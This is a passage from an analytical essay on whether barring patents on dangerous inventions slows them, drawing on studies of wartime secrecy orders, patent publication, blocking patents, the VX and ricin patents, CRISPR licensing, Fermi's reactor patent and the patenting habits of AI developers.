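Consistent with the model, ease of copying largely determines whether an inventor can turn to secrecy, but it is a much weaker predictor of suppression. Fey's machine was easy to copy, but he built it anyway, apparently because a few years of takings were enough for him. A drug is also easy to copy once it is on the market, but it first requires years of expensive trials, which a short head start may never repay. Suppression is therefore most likely when a product is easy to copy and expensive to develop, and its developer has no government customer. Inventions that are easy to copy but cheap to develop are more likely to appear anyway and spread quickly.

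Redirection depends on whether inventors can use their skills elsewhere. A nineteenth-century mechanic could make watches or looms, and a country could specialize in watches over a generation. That shift took longer than a single project and required a neighbouring field in which secrecy worked. A narrow bar on patents makes redirection easier because more neighbouring projects can still be patented. But redirecting inventors achieves little if the neighbouring work is just as dangerous.

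I expect a patent bar to have the smallest effect in fields where lead time is the main protection. Firms there may still take out patents, but they make their money before a rival catches up, and a bar doesn't change how long catching up takes.

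## What is lost, and what danger is avoided, when an invention is not published?

Keeping a dangerous invention secret withholds its description both from inventors who could put it to good use and from the people a government wants to stop. The loss from barring patents and the danger avoided therefore both depend on how much people learn from patents.

The best evidence comes from the Second World War, when the United States put thousands of inventions under secrecy orders for a few years and then lifted nearly all of the orders on one day.

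### How the wartime orders worked

From July 1940, patent examiners sent applications that touched on national defence to a special office, where reviewers from military and civilian agencies read them. One reviewer asked himself whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information. If any agency wanted secrecy, the patent office imposed it. The inventor received a standard letter that forbade disclosure, offered no appeal and suggested tendering the invention to the government.

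Lifting a secrecy order early required all the agencies to agree and took two to six months, so reviewers tended to "play it safe" and leave it in force. By mid-June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 orders. In a 2023 study in *Management Science*, Gross found 8,475 of the applications in archives. Secrecy orders covered 45 percent of the cryptography patents filed between 1939 and 1945, and 38 percent of those on radar.

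The reviewers picked out important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Despite the delay, later patents cited the secret ones more often than others from the same field and year. Gross therefore compared patents kept secret for longer with those kept secret for less time. Most secrecy orders ended on 30 November 1945, regardless of when the inventor had applied, so an order delayed a patent filed in 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but hardly delayed one filed in 1945. As a further check, he used about 13,000 patents that the reviewers had considered but not made secret.

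### What the affected firms did

Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war to see how they responded to secrecy. The table gives his estimates, in percentage points, of how much less likely a firm was to take out any patents in a field over five years if all of its wartime applications in that field had become secret than if none had.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
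| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Wartime research contract | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | −18 | −18 |

Firms moved away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders and were still avoiding those fields 15 years after the war. Some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. The estimates for contractors and for larger firms are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

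Gross could not be certain whether the firms had given up research or continued it in secret, as officials feared in August 1945. He leans towards a real cut in research. He argues that large firms can switch more easily between patents and trade secrets, so they should have reacted most if only legal strategy had changed, but small firms reacted most.

I find this less convincing than it sounds, because he counted the firms that applied for patents in the field. A small firm that files one application every five years drops out of the count by skipping one, while a large firm drops out only if it gives up every application in the field. The same proportional cut in patenting would therefore show up much more clearly among small firms, whatever its cause.

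The officials' worry came up again in 2012, when the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that matter to the American economy but not to defence. Lawyers' and patent owners' associations replied that the change would discourage research or drive it away from the patent system, but like the officials, they did not know which.

The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched five editions of Du Pont's product catalogue, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Du Pont's customers apparently waited a few years for these products, unless another product did the same job in the meantime.

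### What later inventors missed

Later patents cite earlier ones that they resemble or build on, so citations roughly measure follow-on invention. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. This figure adjusts for the difference between ordinary patents filed in those two years. Longer secrecy therefore seems to have reduced follow-on invention.

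Two details support this reading. Firms did not cite their own secret patents any less, which makes sense because a secrecy order can't hide an invention from the company that made it. The effect was also absent among research contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

The shortfall was concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it later faded. Gross describes this as a lost generation of inventions rather than a permanently forgotten line of research. He also cautions that the orders may have had little effect on total invention, because the fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war.

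Wartime was unusual, but a later study of peacetime secrecy orders reached a similar conclusion. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examined secrecy orders issued under the 1951 Act for patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study looked at the older patents that each secret invention built on. If a secret patent hides a step in a line of research, fewer people should continue that line.

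De Rassenfosse and colleagues found 505 older patents cited by inventions that were kept secret for at least three years. They matched these with 1,244 patents cited by public inventions, from the same fields and years and with equally many citations before the secrecy began. During the secrecy period, the comparison patents received an average of 3.72 further citations and those cited by secret inventions received 2.33, which is 37 percent fewer. (They report 41 percent, mainly because they divide the gap by the average for both groups together.) The gap was still there five years after the secret patents were published.

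Secrecy orders lasting less than a year had no measurable effect, because American patents in those years stayed unpublished until they were granted, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. This result makes it less likely that patents leading to secret inventions were just less promising, but doesn't rule it out, since long orders may have covered different kinds of technology from short ones.

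As in Gross's study, citations cannot reveal inventions that nobody filed. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore analysed defence contractors separately, since they were the most likely to know that a field was sensitive and to keep quiet about their own work in it. Citations from both groups fell, but those from contractors fell less than those from everyone else, so the decline is not just due to defence insiders filing fewer patents.

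### How far this applies to a patent bar

Unlike a patent bar, a secrecy order restricts publication, foreign applications and often sales. National Cash Register, an American company, risked losing its British patent rights because the American order barred it from pursuing an application as the British authorities wanted. Under a patent bar, the company could have published the invention and sold it anywhere. The losses Gross measured combine the effects of all these restrictions, and he could not isolate the effect of lacking a patent.

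In other ways a bar on patents is harsher than a wartime secrecy order, because it is permanent and firms know about it in advance. During the war, firms learned of a secrecy order only after they had made the invention and filed for a patent, but under a bar they can decide not to do the work at all. The effects of a bar could therefore be larger or smaller than the wartime figures.

Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret. His results come from radar, rubber, chemicals and similar technologies. Unlike bomb designers, many inventors in these fields had large civilian markets to lose.

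The loss of follow-on invention carries over best to a bar on patents, provided the inventor responds by keeping the invention secret. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that a patent encourages disclosure beyond the patent document, because inventors with legal protection can safely discuss their work at trade fairs or publish it in journals. An inventor who cannot get protection has a reason to withhold all of this, so a bar may keep much more than the text of a patent from the public.

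### What earlier publication changed

Other researchers have studied the reverse case, in which patent applications became public sooner but inventors kept their exclusive rights. Until late 2000, the American patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing. A 1999 law then required publication 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

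Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested the effect on 316,563 American applications that each had a European twin, meaning an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had published at 18 months all along, so the twins show what would have happened without the new law. After the change, citations to the American patents rose by 14.7 percent over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29 percent sooner. (The working paper puts the speed-up in publication at about two years. In the version that Hegde and colleagues published in 2023, it is about a year and a half.)

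The laureates' fear does not seem to have come true. Firms increased their research spending by 4 percent when their patents were published about 16 months sooner than they otherwise would have been. Inventors also wasted less effort. Very similar patents became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests they found out earlier when a rival was already working on the same thing. According to *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, biomedical firms licensed their inventions about ten months earlier because potential buyers could now see what was available.

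Under the 1999 law, applicants could opt out of early publication if they gave up seeking patents abroad. Graham and Hegde found in *Disclosing patents' secrets* that applicants still moved towards disclosure once the law took effect. Small American inventors who chose secrecy ended up with the narrowest and least valuable patents. Most inventors apparently don't mind publishing as long as they can expect a patent. A patent bar removes that expectation, so their willingness to publish under the 1999 law is weak evidence of what they would do under a bar.

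The opening of new patent libraries provides another test. Before the Internet, anyone who wanted to search the full text of American patents had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of a few designated libraries. Between 1975 and 1997 the government tried to put at least one such library in every state. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with areas in the same states around 267 similar libraries that held government documents but no patents.

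In the five years after a patent library opened, patenting within 15 miles rose by 8 to 20 percent relative to comparison areas. The growth came mainly from patents containing technical words that were new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if people were picking up ideas from what they read. The libraries did not open in order of technical importance (Honolulu got one before San Francisco), so it is less likely that they merely followed local booms. In an earlier version of the study, Furman and colleagues (2018) found that the advantage disappeared once the Internet arrived and people could read patents anywhere.

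### Do inventors read patents?

Many legal scholars doubt that people learn much from patents. Roin (2005), in *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System*, concluded that "patent disclosures play an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers". Applicants have an incentive to claim as much as possible while revealing as little as possible. Much of what they do reveal is available elsewhere, such as in journals or the product itself. Some companies tell their engineers not to read patents, because a court can award higher damages against someone who knowingly infringes one.

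In *Patent Disclosure*, Fromer (2009) agreed with much of this diagnosis but wanted to make patent documents more useful to engineers. In *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law*, Devlin (2010) thought reformers should be careful, since stricter disclosure requirements could weaken the incentive to invent.

Ouellette's survey of nanotechnology researchers, *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), is the best-known reply. Many of the researchers did read patents, and most of those who read them for scientific reasons said they had found useful technical information. They worked in a young field close to basic science, so their habits may not be typical of engineers elsewhere.

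In the library study, Furman and colleagues found the strongest effect in chemistry, where patents tend to specify substances and procedures, and weaker effects in other fields. They accept that this gives the sceptics qualified support. Whether people learn anything from patents therefore seems to depend on the field, which partly reconciles the two sides.

The more useful information the patents in a field disclose, the more other inventors lose when those patents are barred, but the more harm the bar may prevent by keeping that information from attackers. The evidence that patents disclose useful information is strongest in chemistry, where a malicious reader could also do serious damage.

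### When less follow-on invention is the aim

Gross's results give some reason to think that secrecy can reduce follow-on invention. Economists usually consider such a reduction harmful, but a legislator who wants fewer people to improve nerve agents would welcome it.

To see whether the wartime secrecy orders kept technology hidden, Gross traced 1,143 terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. Nearly 100 came from secret patents. Until 1945, other patents and books used these secret terms no more than terms from ordinary patents, relative to pre-war levels. Use of the secret terms then jumped in both and remained higher for at least a decade.

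The orders were not the only reason for this. During the war the armed forces also classified their own work on radar and other sensitive technologies, and much of that secrecy eased when the war ended. Gross's comparison cannot separate the effect of the orders from the effect of this classification. It does suggest that wartime secrecy as a whole worked reasonably well for about five years, backed by severe penalties and by inventors who mostly wanted their own side to win. A patent bar carries no penalty for publishing and has no such shared motive behind it.

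Secrecy, when it works, holds back useful work as well as dangerous work. Suppose ten groups would have built on a published chemical, nine to make pesticides or medicines and one to make a weapon (invented figures). If secrecy cuts all follow-on work by 40 percent, it prevents the equivalent of 3.6 useful projects and 0.4 dangerous ones. That could still be worthwhile if the weapon might kill thousands of people, but not if the weapon project would probably fail anyway. Less is lost when an invention has no peaceful use, which is one argument for the narrow American bar on patenting inventions useful solely in atomic weapons.

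### The VX and ricin patents

American law has no equivalent bar for chemical or biological weapons, and governments have sometimes published patents on them. VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, grew out of British pesticide research in the 1950s. British officials kept patent specifications on it secret for years before they became public in the 1970s. In January 1975, newspapers reported that anyone could read the specifications in a library, and the public was alarmed that terrorists might do so. Officials reportedly took copies off the shelves, but they could not recall copies that people had already made.

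In 1952, the US Army applied for a patent on preparing ricin, a poison found in castor beans. The patent office granted the patent in 1962. It remained openly available for roughly four decades, until the office removed it from its online database in about 2004 because of concern about terrorism.

It is unclear whether either patent ever helped an attacker. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made VX and killed a man with it in 1994, but it had trained chemists, a lot of money and its own laboratories. People with those resources can learn from many sources, and people without them may fail even with a full description. A published patent is probably most useful to a group in between, which has some technical skill but would otherwise have to work out important details.

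A bar on patents for chemical and biological weapons would have kept both documents out of the patent system. However, the Army had no competitors in ricin production to exclude, and it could have avoided publication by not applying. Officials in both countries could also have kept the applications secret for longer. These cases are better evidence of careless declassification than of a commercial incentive that only a patent bar could remove.

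Withholding a document before publication can keep its contents secret, but withdrawing it afterwards mostly inconveniences casual readers and alerts everyone else that it is worth finding.

### Who is hurt by silence, and who is hindered?

Publishing a dangerous discovery can help both the people who would misuse it and the people who would defend against them. Researchers call the net effect the offence-defence balance. To use invented figures again, suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and defenders stop half of them, so five succeed. Publication doubles the attempts to 20. If defenders also learn enough to stop 80 percent, only four succeed. If defenders cannot use the information, they still stop only half, and ten succeed. With these figures, publication reduces the number of successful attacks only if defenders can then stop more than 75 percent of attempts.

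In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that what is lost and what danger is avoided by not publishing depend partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. They also depend on how much effort defenders can put into finding a countermeasure, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to get everyone to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research, but they compared it with other fields and warned against applying one field's publication habits to another.

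Publication favours defenders most in software, where the manufacturer can often write a fix within weeks of a security flaw's discovery and send it to users over the Internet. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosing a flaw raised the chance of a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

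But disclosure also helps attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found that attacks exploiting unreported software flaws typically went on for 312 days before the flaw became public, and that the number of attacks then grew by a factor of up to 100,000. Security researchers therefore commonly tell the manufacturer first and the public a few months later, once a fix is ready.

Human biology can't be patched over the Internet the way software can. If someone publishes a way to make a poison more potent, an antidote may take ten years to develop, and there may never be one. The case for withholding the details is therefore much stronger than it is for a software flaw, particularly if few attackers would discover them independently.

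Secrecy can still hurt defenders in such a field. In 2013, public health scientists in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that would work against it. When other laboratories were eventually able to study the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. More open sharing would probably have settled the question sooner, although the scientists could not have known that when they withheld the sequence.

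Regulators need not lose as much information as outside researchers, because the law can require inventors to report to the government in confidence, as the nuclear reporting duty did. But officials who receive confidential reports can consult only a small circle of experts, and the public cannot check whether the officials have understood the danger. Competing firms that can't read about each other's failures will also repeat them, and in a dangerous field those failures may include accidents.

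Secrecy probably delays imitators with limited skills the most. A hostile state with good scientists can often rediscover or steal the invention, and the nuclear record suggests that secrecy delays such a state by a few years at best. The state may also gain more from a published patent than a domestic firm would, because a patent is enforceable only where it was granted. A foreign laboratory can use the description freely unless the inventor has also obtained a patent in that country.

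A patent bar leaves the decision to publish with the inventor, who is usually more concerned about competitors than attackers. A company might keep quiet about a weakness in its product because the news would hurt sales, even if defenders urgently need to know about it. A university scientist who wants credit for a discovery may publish a dangerous method in a journal, and a patent bar does not prevent this.

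## Can granting a patent slow a technology more than denying one?

A patent might contain a dangerous method even after a scientist has published it in a journal, when secrecy no longer can. The patent's owner can refuse to license the method to anyone and sue companies that use it anyway. Barring such patents could therefore speed the technology up if owners would have used this power, or if patents obstruct later inventors even when nobody intends it.

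### Do patents hold back later inventors?

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied patents that American judges had struck down. They did this because valuable inventions attract both patents and imitators, so comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones can't show whether patents slow a technology. At the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent disputes, a computer randomly assigns three judges to each case. One judge voted against the patent in 24 percent of cases and another in 76 percent, so whether a patent survived depended partly on which judges were assigned.

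Galasso and Schankerman collected 1,357 patent rulings from 1983 to 2008, 39 percent of which struck down at least part of the patent. They counted how often other owners' patents cited each disputed patent in the five years after the ruling. Applicants must still cite a relevant patent after a court has struck it down. Striking down a patent raised citations by about 50 percent on average, so a patent that stayed in force received about a third fewer citations than it would have without protection. The rise began only after two years, which suggests that firms were starting new projects and not just reacting to news of the ruling.

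The effect varied greatly between fields:

| Field | Estimated rise in citations after a patent fell |
|---|---|
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | 320% |
| Electronics | 203% |
| Computers and communications | 178% |
| Drugs, chemicals, mechanical technology | No clear effect |

These estimates depend on how complex each field is and how many owners share its patents. When Galasso and Schankerman analysed each field separately, they still found the effect in medical instruments and computers, but found no significant effect in electronics. They also checked two fields without using citations. After a patent was invalidated, submissions of new medical devices for approval increased, but clinical trials of related drugs did not increase significantly.

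The whole effect came from patents owned by large firms, and most of the additional citations came from small firms. A small firm may struggle to negotiate a licence because it has few patents of its own to offer in exchange.

Galasso and Schankerman attribute the blocking to failed negotiations. To illustrate their model with invented figures, suppose an improvement costs 10 to develop and is worth either 18 or 12. Two firms could develop it, and both know its value, but the patent's owner doesn't. The owner can ask for a fee of 2, which a firm will always accept, or 8, which a firm will accept only if the improvement is worth 18. If the two values are equally likely, the higher fee earns more on average, so the owner asks for 8 and half of the improvements are never developed. Without the patent, each firm worries that the other will get there first, but at least one of them develops the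 improvement 77 percent of the time.

The result reverses if only one improvement in ten is worth 18. The owner then does better by asking for 2, and every improvement goes ahead, whereas only 60 percent would without the patent. The licence helps because it assures one firm that it won't face a rival. An owner who wanted to stop the technology would refuse to license at either fee. Since the owners in the court cases were mostly trying to make money, the measured effect may understate how much a deliberate refusal could slow a technology.

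### The evidence from human genes

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found no evidence that patents on human genes had an important effect on later scientific research or on the development of products using those genes. They studied American patent applications that claimed human gene sequences, at a time when such patents were still available. They tested for an effect in two ways, first by comparing genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and then by using the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others.

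Galasso and Schankerman report in their review that earlier studies found intellectual property reduced follow-on research in biomedicine by 20 to 40 percent. One of these studies, by Williams, examined genes sequenced by the company Celera, but Celera controlled its data mainly through contracts, not patents. A company may obstruct later researchers more by restricting access to data than by patenting something everyone can read about.

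The court study and the gene study can be reconciled because a few patents seem to block a lot of work while the great majority block very little. Galasso and Schankerman found no clear effect for most of the patents they studied, even though patents that reach an appeals court are unusually valuable. Granting patents on a whole class of dangerous inventions would therefore not reliably slow their development.

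### Would a bar have the same effect as losing in court?

Galasso and Schankerman warn that striking down one patent is very different from having no patents. The firms in their study had invested in research because they expected patent protection, and they had already published their inventions. If patents were barred, some of those firms would do less research, and others would keep their results secret.

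These losses can outweigh the gain from removing blocking. Suppose 100 patented inventions each lead to two later ones, or 200 in total, and that without patents each would lead to three, in line with the average increase of 50 percent. If a bar on patents causes inventors to abandon or hide 20 of the original inventions, the remaining 80 lead to 240 later ones, and the field speeds up. If they abandon or hide 40, the remaining 60 lead to only 180. In this example, a bar speeds up follow-on invention only if inventors abandon or hide fewer than a third of the original inventions. In chemicals, where Galasso and Schankerman found no clear blocking effect, a bar may not produce any speedup to offset even a small loss.

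### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, the physicist who later campaigned for secrecy about fission, applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. The War Office was not interested, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936 and kept it secret. A British law of 1907 allowed inventors to assign weapon patents to the government to be kept secret.

Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard wanted British officials to examine his idea and pay for research on it, and didn't expect a patent to stop the Germans. So Szilard was trying to start a secret programme, although people often describe his patent as an attempt to keep the bomb from Germany. He failed, because the officials kept the patent secret but did not fund the work.

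They had good reason to be sceptical. Nobody had discovered fission yet, and Szilard's patent only described what would follow if some nuclear reaction started by one neutron released more than one. He planned to search for such a reaction by firing neutrons at many materials, and he wanted to start with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein thinks the patent helped mainly by keeping Szilard thinking about chain reactions, so that he quickly saw the importance of fission when chemists in Berlin discovered it.

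Szilard's patent could hardly have restrained anyone, because other physicists couldn't read it and it had no force in Germany. Any protection came from secrecy, and he could have kept the idea secret without writing a patent.

### A patent on human-animal chimeras

In December 1997, Stuart Newman, an American cell biologist (not the Newman who wrote about the 1946 Act), and Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology, applied for an American patent on chimeras, animals that contain both human and animal cells. Neither wanted to make one. They planned to refuse licences to everyone else for as long as the patent lasted, and to start a public debate about patents on living things.

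The patent office repeatedly rejected the application, partly because some of the creatures would have been too close to human, and the two had given up by 2005. They considered the refusal a success because it suggested that nobody else could patent such a creature either. In 2011 Congress explicitly barred patents on human organisms.

Denying the patent did not suppress research on animal embryos containing human cells. A team led from the Salk Institute in California reported pig embryos containing human cells in 2017, and researchers in China and the United States reported monkey embryos containing human cells in 2021.

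Granting the patent might not have slowed the research much more than denying it. The patent would have expired in December 2017, before the monkey experiments appeared, and an American patent would not have covered laboratories in China. It might have discouraged American companies from investing in the field. It might also have deterred some universities, because American courts give researchers only a very narrow exemption from patent claims, much narrower than the atomic research exemption of 1946. But an owner who sued university scientists would have had to pay for the lawsuits without earning anything from the patent.

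### Licences that forbid some uses

A patent owner can more easily refuse some uses than all of them, because the permitted uses bring in money. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR, a method of editing genes. In 2016 it licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto for use in crops, but barred the company from using it for gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population), seeds that grow into sterile plants, or commercial tobacco products.

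This arrangement is promising as a restraint because Monsanto needed a licence to sell its products without legal risk, regulators and competitors would see those products, and the company had far more to lose from a lawsuit than to gain from a forbidden use. But it is hard to know whether the conditions changed what Monsanto did, since it might not have pursued the three applications even without them.

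Licence conditions bind only people who need the licence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally. The criminal law acted too late to prevent the experiment, and a patent owner would have been no better able to stop him in time.

### Time, borders and infringers

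Even a determined owner loses control when the patent expires. Galasso and Schankerman found that striking down a patent more than 15 years old had no measurable effect. By then the owner had little time left to block anyone, and many inventors had probably moved on to newer technology.

Galasso and Schankerman also found a significant rise in citations only from American inventors. This is consistent with US patents mainly restraining people in the United States, although they suggest instead that foreign inventors face other costs in patenting there. A patent owner can apply in many countries, but has to pay in each and will usually miss some.

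A patent owner also cannot always get a court order to stop an infringer. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not automatically order an infringer to stop using a patented invention. The owner has to show, among other things, that money would not be adequate compensation, which is difficult for an owner who sells nothing and has lost no customers. Someone who patented a technology to suppress it could therefore win the case and receive only a royalty. The judge must also consider the public interest, which might help the owner get an order if the technology is plainly dangerous.

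A patent also publishes instructions that a terrorist group can follow even if law-abiding companies do not. A patent meant to restrain a technology is therefore worst suited to inventions that a small group can use in private, where infringement is also hardest to detect.

### Fermi's patent and the government

A 1910 rule lets the US government use a patented invention and pay the owner later. The rule now also protects contractors who use the invention for the government with its consent. The owner can't get a court order to stop the work.

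Fermi's patent on slowing neutrons is the best nuclear example. He and four colleagues from Rome applied for it in the United States in October 1935 and received it in July 1940. By December 1942 Fermi was in Chicago running the first nuclear reactor, which depended on slow neutrons. According to Turchetti, the officers in charge had decided to use existing patents and promise compensation later.

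Fermi and his colleague Emilio Segrè knew about this use because they worked on the project. Gabriello Giannini, the businessman whose company held the patent, didn't know, and the two physicists feared that telling him would break the Espionage Act. He realized what the patent might be worth only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A patent holder outside the bomb project who wanted to stop it would have had the same trouble finding out that the project was using his invention.

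The negotiations over payment lasted nearly a decade:

| Date | Amount under discussion |
|---|---|
| October 1945 | About $900,000, agreed informally with Vannevar Bush |
| June 1946 | At least $450,000, offered by the owners' lawyer |
| October 1948 | $1.9 million, in a formal claim to the Atomic Energy Commission |
| August 1950 | $10 million, in a lawsuit |
| Summer 1953 | $300,000, the final settlement |

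The Commission's lawyer denied in 1949 that the process was essential to making bomb material. He also objected that Fermi was advising the Commission while claiming money from it. Another inventor, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, less than a month after the lawsuit. The press called him a spy, which left his former colleagues unable to hold out for more money. Franco Rasetti, also an inventor, complained that the officials could "do whatever they want". Each inventor except Pontecorvo finally received about $28,000 after tax.

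The reactors kept running throughout the dispute. Fermi and his colleagues wanted to be paid, but if they had instead refused on principle to license the patent, the programme would still have continued and they would have had the same claim for money.

Owners did no better abroad, where a Canadian court rejected a similar claim in the early 1960s. The Dutch company Philips, which held exclusive European rights to the process, asked the American Commission for about $20 million and got nothing. But it eventually reached a commercial agreement with the British atomic authority to sell radioactive isotopes.

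### Threatening to take patents away

Since a patent can't stop a government from building or using a weapon, *Leveraging Intellectual Property to Prevent Nuclear War* (Pearce, 2022) proposes threatening the patents a country already has. Under an international agreement, if one state attacked another with nuclear weapons, everyone could use the attacker's patented inventions for free. This threat would work only if countries had granted the patents in the first place.

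Pearce multiplies each nuclear state's patents by an estimated value and divides the total by the country's annual output. Using a low estimate of $156,000 per patent, he calculates that France would need 40 years of output to make up the loss of its patents, India 5.4 years and Pakistan 1.2 years. North Korea had no patents in force, so the threat of losing them would not affect it.

These periods appear to be about a thousand times too long. The United States has more than 3 million patents in force, worth about half a trillion dollars at Pearce's low value. US output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so the loss would equal roughly nine days of output, not the 25 years he gives. If the same error affects the other countries, France's 40 years becomes about two weeks. A separate estimate he cites values American patents at $3 trillion, which is still only about seven weeks of output.

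That penalty would still be expensive, and it would fall on large companies with political influence. But losing a few weeks' output would probably not deter a government prepared to risk nuclear retaliation. Pearce also acknowledges that losing patents may eventually make a country more inventive. He cites research which found that German invention rose by 30 percent after the United States made German patents available to American firms during the First World War.

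### Where a patent could restrain a technology

A restraining patent has the best chance where companies need the invention, sell the results openly and have no good substitute for it. The owner also has to be willing to give up the income and pay for lawsuits. On these criteria, the possibilities look roughly like this:

| Technology | Main users | Could a patent owner restrain it? |
|---|---|---|
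| Atomic weapons | Governments | No, the owner could only claim payment |
| Nerve agents and poisons | Hostile states and terrorists | Hardly, because they ignore patents |
| Chimera research | Universities | Perhaps a little, mostly in commercial work |
| Gene-edited seeds | Large companies | Yes, for some uses until the patent expires |

The American bar on patenting atomic weapons gives up almost no chance to slow the technology through a patent holder's refusal to license, because the government, the only lawful customer, could have ignored the refusal.

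Barring patents on commercial biotechnology could remove a useful way to restrict it. If nobody could patent a gene-editing method, nobody could license it on condition that users avoid gene drives. Legislators could instead ban gene drives directly, which would bind everyone in the country and wouldn't expire after 20 years as a patent does. But a ban may take years to pass, while a patent owner can write the condition into the first licence.

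This advantage depends on who gets the patent. The Broad Institute is a non-profit that cares about its reputation with other scientists, whereas a start-up that needs money has a strong reason to license as many uses as it can. Most patents on a dangerous commercial technology would probably go to owners who wanted to sell it, and the patents would help them raise the money to do so.

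## How do AI developers protect hazardous research now?

The companies that build the most capable AI models rely mainly on secrecy, although no law stops them from patenting their methods. They patent features that customers can see and keep secret most of what they know about training models. They treat hazardous research much like their other research, because a method that makes a model better at finding software flaws, for example, can help both ordinary customers and attackers.

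### What the companies patent

Developers with similarly advanced models seek very different numbers of patents. IFI Claims' *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) and IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026), which draws on the same data, give these numbers of AI patent applications for 2025:

| Company | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
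| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |

The 2025 figures show no AI patent applications from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, or Elon Musk's xAI. A year earlier, Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025) reported a ranking in which Meta was outside the top ten. The 2025 figures probably count applications published that year, most of them filed in 2023 or 2024. Google also sells phones, advertising and many other products that use AI, so its total doesn't show how much of the work behind its best models it patents.

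OpenAI's patent portfolio is small enough to read in full. According to PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a commercial analysis, the company owns 69 patent families (groups of filings on the same invention). It filed 49 itself, none before mid-2022, and got the other 20 by buying a chip start-up and a database company. Some inventions appear in several families, so the 69 cover only about 35 inventions.

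Most of OpenAI's patents cover things a competitor could see and imitate, such as the way ChatGPT edits a document. OpenAI filed for its Canvas writing tool three days before launching it, and for its Sora video generator the day before announcing it. PatentVest slightly overstates the case when it concludes that none of the patents cover the underlying science, meaning the design of the model, the main stage of training and the methods of making a model behave. PatentVest itself puts six of the patents in a group on training, scaling and safety, and another covers a way to train a model to operate a computer by showing it videos.

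Anthropic owns about 17 patent families, and PatentVest estimates that it filed only about one of them itself, on an AI agent that operates a computer. Nearly all the others are older patents that it acquired, the oldest from IBM. This is hard to reconcile with seven American applications in one year, but a family can contain several applications, and Anthropic may have filed new ones in families it had bought.

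OpenAI also pledges, in *Our approach to patents* (2025), to use its patents only defensively. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to October 2024 and notes that OpenAI can still countersue anyone who sues it. The pledge also lapses for anyone who engages in activities that "harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB criticized these exceptions as very broad in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024). On a loose reading, a successful competitor harms OpenAI and so would lose the pledge's protection. Courts have little experience with such promises. Lenarczyk and Aboy's *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025) traces the first judicial analysis of one to a British dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech.

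A defensive patent deters lawsuits by threatening a countersuit, so it doesn't help against a patent owner that sells no AI products. In July 2026 the University of Tennessee's licensing arm accused Anthropic of infringing two neural-network patents. Ritti (2026) reported in *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents* that the university had never asserted the patents before and that other universities might now review their own portfolios.

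### Could they patent more?

American patent law probably doesn't explain why these companies patent so little of their research. The *Alice* ruling on abstract ideas is an obstacle because training a model consists largely of mathematics, but the US Patent Office has recently become much more willing to accept training methods.

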